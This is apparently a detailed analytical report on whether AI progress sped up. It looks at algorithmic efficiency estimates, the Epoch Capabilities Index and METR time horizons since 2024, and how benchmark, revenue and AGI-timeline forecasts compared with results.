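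The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models that all use the same modern design, each with more compute than the last and with no new inventions after the first model. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all against ordinary Transformers, because the design's efficiency is always twice theirs.

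The 63% comes entirely from growth in compute, which they assume is 4.1-fold a year, so faster growth in spending can look like faster algorithmic progress. These figures imply that the advantage over LSTMs is roughly proportional to F^0.35, where F is compute. If compute grew tenfold a year instead, the same design would seem to improve 2.2-fold a year, and if compute stopped growing, the measured progress would stop too.

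It is unclear how much of the historical record this explains. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, and their estimate for 2023 extrapolates across several orders of magnitude of compute. Ho and colleagues had tried letting the scaling exponents change over time and found the effect negligible, though a regression on noisy historical results could easily miss it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that causation may also run the other way, with researchers developing methods that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, they might have found different improvements had compute stopped growing.

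### Data, distillation and later training

"Algorithmic progress" also includes gains that have little to do with algorithms, such as those from better data, which is why *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* objects to the name. Patel and Han tested this by combining training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, a third of what multiplying the two would suggest, so combining separately measured improvements this way can badly overstate progress. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have more capacity for mediocre text, while some recipe improvements help only at scale.

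Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, complicates measurements of training efficiency. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the earlier language model BERT for 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. If developers distil more models each year, measured efficiency grows faster, though distillation doesn't show how to train the original frontier model with less compute. Epoch AI left known distilled models out of its main estimate. Including them changed the result only from sixfold to fivefold, but labs often don't disclose distillation, so the original sample may already have contained some distilled models.

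Training after pretraining has become much more important since late 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason step by step. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. If other improvements tripled efficiency every year and the switch to reasoning happened within a single year, efficiency would rise 30-fold that year and threefold the next. An analyst who fitted one trend line to both years would report a gain of about 9.5-fold a year, and might conclude that the pace of progress had tripled when there had only been a one-time gain on top of an unchanged yearly rate.

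Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which F leaves out. Most estimates also omit the compute used for training after pretraining, because developers publish little about it. MIRI assumes that this later training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most models in its sample, but Grok 4 used a lot of compute for it.

### Is there a rise since 2024?

The best argument for a real speed-up comes from the formula for the yearly saving. On the scale of the Rosetta paper, the break Epoch AI found in April 2024 raised growth in the frontier score from 0.352 a year to 0.689. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout and k stayed at 0.168, the implied saving rose from 1.8-fold a year to 13-fold, and the halving time fell from 14 months to about three. With k from any of the three Llama families, the growth rate of efficiency at least triples. It rises by a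 larger factor than the growth rate of capabilities because compute growth didn't speed up, so methods have to account for the whole change.

If the break in the scores is real, this shows only that the part of progress not explained by training compute has grown faster. A one-off gain from reasoning, extra compute at answer time, more distillation or a change in k could account for some of the speedup. Epoch AI's essay also raises the possibility that progress has sped up in recent years, but doesn't estimate by how much.

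The catch-up data don't show the same rise. When MIRI used only models released from July 2024, the median saving was 16.6-fold a year, compared with 16.1-fold for the whole period from March 2023. This is only weak evidence against a speed-up, because most capability levels have no models from before July 2024. But few other comparisons change the dates while keeping the method the same.

Researchers could extend Patel and Han's experiment to distinguish faster progress from a changing measure. They would train each year's recipe on each year's data at several compute budgets and score all the models on the same tests. If methods were improving faster, the compute saving at a fixed budget would grow from year to year. If the savings depended only on scale, they would be larger at larger budgets but would not grow over time at a fixed budget. The existing runs aren't enough to test this because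 they stop at 10^19 operations, about a fifty-millionth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, and are noisy enough that one newer recipe and one newer dataset did worse than their predecessors. They also leave out later stages of training.

Historical data could help if developers released a family of models with the same recipe every year, so that a change in k would show up. They would also need to count all the compute, including what they used for teacher models, synthetic data, later training and inference. Whitfill also suggests looking for events that changed how much compute labs used but not how good their methods were, which might include a delayed chip delivery.

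MIRI made a testable forecast that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 on the index after about 1.9 × 10^23 operations of training. That is a twentieth of the roughly 3.8 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released in September 2025 and scored 65.9. MIRI's 80% interval ran from a 2-fold to a 200-fold reduction. Even an exact result would give the rate for only one year, so someone would have to repeat the comparison in 2027, with the same version of the index, to see whether the rate had changed.

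## Have measured AI capabilities sped up?

Two industry-wide measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, go back far enough to show a change of pace. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before, but it is much less clear that they are still accelerating. Both are also estimated with fitted statistical models, so a change of pace in either can depend on how its model works.

### How the index puts models on one scale

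A single benchmark is a poor record of progress over several years. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%, so the curve flattens at both ends even if progress is steady. Epoch AI gets around this by fitting many benchmarks at once with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when C is one unit above D, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

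Only the scores are known, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce them. This lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose α is 1 throughout, model X scores 73% on an easy benchmark and model Y scores 50% on a hard one. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. It is therefore two units above the easy benchmark and one below the hard one, so the benchmarks are three units apart. X is one unit above the easy benchmark and Y is level with the hard one, which puts Y two units ahead of X despite its lower score.

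The chain of comparisons is weakest for older models, which have fewer scores. Epoch AI puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. That interval is wider than a year of progress at the rate models were then improving.

### How METR turns success rates into hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates time horizons. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks. The human time for each task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. An AI agent attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50%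 chance of success.

The curve of success rate against task length is shallow. The two horizons given earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, 27 minutes at 80% success and 289 minutes at 50%, are about 3.4 doublings apart, and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 between them. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds by only about a third, so modest changes in success rates can move the horizon by hours. For example, a model with 1.5 times Opus 4.5's odds at every task length would have a 60% chance where Opus 4.5 had 50%. Its 50% horizon would be about twice as long, an increase of almost five hours.

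The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works on them, and agents usually finish much faster than the humans did. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

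### The index since 2022

In its first analysis, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new best score by December 2025, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024, with scores rising by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year after it.

The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one, and the speed-up could be between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold. The date where the two lines meet is even less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-line fit scored better than a single line on the Bayesian information criterion about 80% of the time. This is decent evidence that progress was faster in the later years, but it doesn't show whether the change was sudden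 or gradual, because the analysis did not try a smooth curve.

A second analysis, with data from 1 September 2026, groups the models by type instead of date. It fits one line to ten record-setting models that were not trained to reason step by step, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to thirteen reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. When o1-mini came out, the second line was already 4.7 points above the first, which equals about nine months of progress at the first line's rate. In the terms used earlier, Epoch AI found both a level jump and a slope break.

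The two analyses seem to conflict on when the change happened, since April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models. Most of that gap could come from the method. The first analysis fits two lines that have to meet, so it can't show a jump, and a jump in the data makes the steeper line start earlier. The second analysis's two lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024. The first method would therefore show a jump and a steeper slope in September as a break in the first half of the year.

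But the non-reasoning models don't fit this story so neatly, because their 6 points a year is the average of one very slow year and one fast one. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. The non-reasoning record then climbed 11 points in twelve months, to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Either progress had picked up before anyone released a reasoning model, or GPT-4 was so far ahead that the rest of the industry needed a year to catch up. In the second case, the period before 2024 looks slow partly because of where the series starts.

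### Time horizons

The original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
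|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The new figure for the whole period borrows old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.

A single increase in the growth rate at the beginning of 2024 would give the pattern in the column, even if growth did not keep getting faster. The periods overlap, and each later start leaves out more of the slow early years. The doubling time would therefore fall as the starting date moved towards the beginning of 2024, and then stop falling.

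Changing the tasks also made the recent trend steeper. METR increased the total from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, though it had timed humans on only five of those 31. Its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These January figures are not quite final, because METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. Growth since 2024 is faster than the long-run average on both sets of tasks, but how much faster depends partly on which tasks METR chose.

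In February 2026, a very high time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 led many people to think that growth had sped up again. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as about 12 hours, compared with 3 hours for GPT-5 six months earlier. That is one doubling every three months, the same pace METR had already found for the period since 2024. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Ignoring the uncertainty about GPT-5, those limits imply doubling times of eight months and six weeks. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

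By May 2026, the models had become too good for METR's test. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month, it also added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. After that, the slope of the trend line could depend more on the few remaining hard tasks than on how fast the models were improving.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, presents new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR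 asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Continued exponential growth is not evidence of a further speed-up among public models, though this account of the finding is second-hand.

### Cyber tasks and the 80% horizon

The same models can also be compared by their time horizon at 80% success. A comment on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes this chart as flat after GPT-4, steep while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and back on its earlier slope after o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. If that is right, reasoning models brought a one-time jump in time horizons but no lasting change in how fast they grow. However, this is one person's reading of a few data points, and other readers thought the 50% chart showed no such slowdown.

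The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, took a different view in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). It estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, compared with the earlier seven. The newest models also did better on the institute's own series of cyber tasks than the trend since 2024 predicted. This is the best public sign of a second speed-up. However, it comes from one field, and a one-time jump could explain a few models above the trend line as easily as a steeper slope could.

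### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI published the most thorough comparison in April 2026. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built for the purpose. One combines mathematics benchmarks, from school competition problems to the research-level FrontierMath. The other uses WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both indices use nearly the same formula as the ECI, but give each question, rather than each benchmark, its own difficulty and steepness. For WeirdML, Epoch AI first adjusted the scores for lucky guesses and for questions on which a perfect score is impossible.

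It then fitted eight curves to each series. On all four scales, the slope of a curve is its growth rate.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | Differs between the two kinds of model, with room for a jump |
| Line with at most one break | One line or two | Changes once, or not at all |
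| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Goes to infinity at time t₀ |

A curve with more parameters can always fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its error on models released in the following months. It then added the next model and repeated this until it ran out of data, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI tried five forecast distances, from the next model only to a full year, and decided in advance to judge the curves by their six-month forecasts.

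A single data point might still determine which curve ranked first, so Epoch AI repeated the ranking with each observation left out in turn or, for data converted to daily values, each consecutive tenth of the series. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. Epoch AI also prepared each series in four ways. One version used only record-setting models, another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two used daily values. One of the daily versions drew a straight line between consecutive records so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

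A single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted badly on three of the measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index). Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models predicted best across the three. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no change in trend, as a single straight line fit the data best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. But only about a year of WeirdML data came from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real break. The result is more a reason to be careful about generalizing from the other three measures than evidence against them.

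The reasoning split's win is also less decisive than it seems. On any one measure, several steadily bending curves did about as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain. The split also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in June 2024 could have drawn a quadratic but would probably not have known to start a second line for a kind of model that nobody had released yet. And the three measures that agree are not independent, because they mostly score the same companies' models on programming and mathematics.

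### What changed in 2024

Growth in training compute didn't speed up, so it can't explain the change. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, but that label covers several changes that happened within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and companies let them use more compute for each answer. Epoch AI points out that the effects of these changes can't be separated by their timing.

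How long the faster growth lasts depends on its cause, because some possible causes would run out sooner than others. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 is probably temporary. While reinforcement learning takes up a tiny part of a training run, a company can expand it tenfold at little extra cost. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The post therefore predicted that in 2026 or 2027, growth in time horizons would fall back from about tenfold a year towards the older rate of threefold.

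There are signs that by the middle of 2025, there was little room left to expand reinforcement learning without adding substantially to the total cost of training. In notes to a dataset, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used a tenth as much compute as pretraining for o3, and between a tenth and an equal amount for Grok 4, which came out three months later. Yet the ECI record kept rising by 14 points a year until at least June 2026. Either there was more room for growth than these estimates suggest, or something else became the main source of progress.

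Extra compute at answer time is probably not the whole explanation either. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested a recent OpenAI model on problems it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The model's 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, whereas the same group's earlier forecast, based on models up to April 2026, had a median of 7 minutes for 2028. Long written reasoning can't account for a gain on these problems, because the model wasn't allowed any. However, the new estimate is rough, since the model solved nearly everything in the test, and it comes two years after the change we are trying to explain.

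If any of these explanations is right, the largest gains should come on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because reinforcement learning works best there. Epoch AI warns that its findings may not extend to other work, and little long-run data exists to test whether they do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Those trends don't show whether the pace changed in 2024.

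Evidence from ordinary work is recent and mostly less favorable to the models than benchmarks are. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the length of internal research tasks OpenAI's models complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Hong measured how good the models are, not how fast they improve, and Naam's evidence covers only four months at one company. Neither result refutes the faster trend on benchmarks, but a claim that all useful capabilities sped up in 2024 would need different data.

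### Faster than before, or still getting faster?

Benchmarks provide good evidence that AI progress has been faster since 2024 than before. The ECI and METR's time horizon both show a speed-up, though they use different tasks and methods. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, and an unusually slow 2023 may exaggerate it, but the lower end of Epoch AI's interval for the ECI is 1.3-fold, which excludes a constant rate of progress.

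To show that progress is still accelerating, we would need to find that it sped up again after the change in 2024. In Epoch AI's list of thirteen record-setting reasoning models, the record rose by 13.4 points in the 329 days from o1-mini to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year. In the 306 days from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, it rose by 12.5 points, or 14.9 points a year. Split at GPT-5, the data show no acceleration.

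But if we divide the series two months later, at GPT-5 Pro, the rates become 12.8 points a year before and 18.2 after, a speed-up of more than 40%. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, and both calculations use the same models and scores. A result that depends so heavily on which model divides the series can't establish a second acceleration or rule one out.

The time horizon is little help in detecting a second speed-up, because it became unreliable just when one might have appeared. Of the remaining measures, the UK cyber series suggests there was one, but the ECI line is nearly straight. The industry-wide data fit a single change of pace around 2024 at least as well as continuing acceleration. METR's finding of a further speed-up since October 2025, reported by The Indian Express, covers only Anthropic's models, including some the public has never used.

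New releases will not quickly settle whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's straight-line projection reaches 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a new record on that date. A model that scored 175 on that date would be about four months ahead of the line but still consistent with a steady 14 points a year.

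## Has progress run ahead of forecasts?

On benchmarks, AI has often improved faster than forecasters expected, and the largest recorded forecasting errors date from 2022. AI companies' revenue has also beaten most predictions. But people who predicted general AI by 2025 were wrong, and the best-known scenario of fast progress was too fast by its creators' own assessment.

### Mathematics tests and the surprise of 2022

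In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prize money. One benchmark was MATH, a set of free-response contest problems that Steinhardt's group had built. At least one person had told the group that the benchmark was pointless because models were nowhere near solving such problems.

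In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. Forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% in 2021 to 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the best model reached about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The other two forecasts were closer. Models did somewhat better than expected at understanding video and somewhat worse at classifying images altered to cause errors.

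The MATH forecast was too low partly because of timing. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model whose developers published the result on the day the question closed. One day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the same forecast would have been almost six points too high.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought a wider distribution might have included the MMLU result but very probably not the MATH one. Steinhardt had separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit. Minerva's score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

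Forecasts were more accurate in the second year. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022 and reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU, though not on MATH.

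### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a broader tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of past predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened on four AI questions:

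| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models raised all four scores together, so the four misses are closer to one surprise than to four. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give the whole set a chance of about 1 in 500 on the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. If instead the olympiad result all but guaranteed the other three, the chances would be about 8.6% and 2.3%.

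The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Their better AI forecasts could therefore reflect optimism about their own subject as much as knowledge of it.

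### Newer benchmarks

Some later forecasts were much closer. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited readers to predict five benchmark scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the 421 responses. The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, and on FrontierMath. It was too low on OSWorld (computer use) and Cybench (cybersecurity contests), and too high on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs).

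Respondents could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained it. That is good calibration, but five outcomes are a small test, even with many forecasters.

The overall FrontierMath median was also more accurate because two errors offset each other. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still submitting forecasts, raising the reported record from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts submitted before the announcement had a median about 30% too low, and those submitted after it had a median about 10% too high.

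The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts has been less accurate. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

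That looks like five years of expected progress in a few weeks, but as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two correct answers and 33% is five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, three different problems in all, and GPT-5.2 solved only two that none of them had.

The experts' error is clearer in the panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

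Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling every seven months, so the experts' median matches METR's original trend. A doubling time of 4.2 months, which the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May, would have given a forecast of about six hours.

The panel's longer-range forecasts imply even slower progress. Experts expect an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from Mythos's level, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

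### A scenario that ran too fast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming in early 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions with events and gave each a pace. A pace of 50% means a change the scenario expected to take six months would take a year.

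Overall, the group put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but the figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction equally gives higher results, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which was mostly on schedule.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI research. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this mostly reflects a lower estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario, rather than slow growth since. Progress on time horizons was 104% of the pace in a central run of the group's model, but only 66% of the pace in the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

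In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026), the group regraded the scenario and estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as its working figure. This increase is poor evidence that progress sped up, because the group had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where models had made only a fifth of the predicted gain.

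*AI 2027* was also faster than some of its authors expected. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the scenario's overall timeline was close to the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, when the group began writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, whereas the group's model gave December 2028. Progress can therefore fall behind *AI 2027* and still beat most other forecasts. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would still take over programming by the middle of 2027.

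The table lists the forecasts that had a single number or date. "Readers" are AI Digest's respondents, and the "panel" is the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

| Made | Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind | 57.1% | 68% | 11 points too low |
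| Early 2025 | Cybench, end of 2025 | Readers | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Early 2025 | OSWorld, end of 2025 | Readers | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Early 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Readers | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
| Early 2025 | RE-Bench, end of 2025 (human expert = 1) | Readers | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| Early 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Readers | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
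| Early 2025 | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Readers | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
| Early 2025 | Americans who call technology the country's main problem, end of 2025 | Readers | 2% | 0.6% | Threefold too high |
| April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% | 10 points too high |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | *AI 2027* | $18 billion | $20 billion | 10% too low |
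| April 2025 | OpenAI valued at $500 billion | *AI 2027* | June 2025 | October 2025 | 4 months too early |
| Late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Panel | 14% | At least 33% | At least 19 points too low |
| Spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Panel | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Still open |

### Revenue, spending and compute

Revenue is the main exception to the idea that benchmarks improve quickly while economic effects lag. AI Digest's respondents mostly expected fast AI progress but still underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey form, which gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, more than a third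 too low.

Other signs of AI's importance lagged behind forecasts. Few Americans named technology as the country's main problem, and OpenAI took longer than the scenario predicted to reach a $500 billion valuation. In its August regrading, the AI Futures Project called public concern about AI its largest prediction error. Investors, customers and voters respond to AI at different speeds, so forecasts of "economic and social impact" can't be judged as a single category.

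Forecasts of compute have held up better than forecasts of what developers would do with it. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson both built models that use growth in compute to predict when advanced AI will arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander finds in a retrospective (quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*) that both models were close on companies' willingness to spend and on computation per dollar. Neither model included the length of training runs.

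Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they assumed was 30% a year and Alexander puts at 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows by a factor of 3.7 at 30% and 243 at 200%, so this input is off by a factor of about 65. Alexander traces Cotra's figure mainly to Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, an easy target on which researchers had already found most of the savings. The size of the error is uncertain, but nearly all published estimates of algorithmic progress are well above 30% a year.

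The compute predictions in *AI 2027* were mostly on schedule too. The possible exception is the size of the largest single training run. The AI Futures Project thinks no run had used substantially more compute than that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but the group is very unsure because companies disclose so little.

A newer infrastructure forecast cannot be checked for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects the world's largest data centers to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is growth of about 17% a year. Superforecasters expect 86 gigawatts and the public expects 83.

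### Dates for general AI

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of general AI, but we can see how they have moved. About 1,800 people have predicted on Metaculus when the first "weakly general" AI system will be announced. In early 2020 the median was around 2051. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that it later fell to January 2026, but that month passed without the announcement. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave a median of October 2027 in February 2025, and by June 2026 the median was June 2028. A July reading shows September 2027, but that forecast is earlier than the others from 2026 and may not reflect a lasting change.

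A forecast's median date can move later without any discouraging news. If a forecaster thinks there is the same chance of a breakthrough every month, each month without one moves the median a month later. Between February 2025 and June 2026, the Metaculus median moved only eight months later in 16 months, so the median wait shrank from 32 months to 24. The shift is also small compared with the uncertainty. In June 2026, the middle half of the crowd's distribution ran from November 2026 to March 2032.

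In 2025, some researchers who follow AI closely moved their forecasts to later dates, but they have since reversed course. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* then reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 were well above expectations, and that Opus 4.6 was above them again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo also moved his median date for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

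Broad surveys give much later dates. In the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 1,714 AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, according to a summary in *Futures of Intelligence* (2026). If no such machines exist at the end of 2027, that will be only weak evidence against the 10% forecast. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for general AI, assuming it arrives this century. Their definition leaves out physical work, so 2050 is not directly comparable with the 2047 date.

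### Which forecasters did best

Across all 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Participants from the educated public did much worse and would have ranked near the 3rd percentile of the other participants. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

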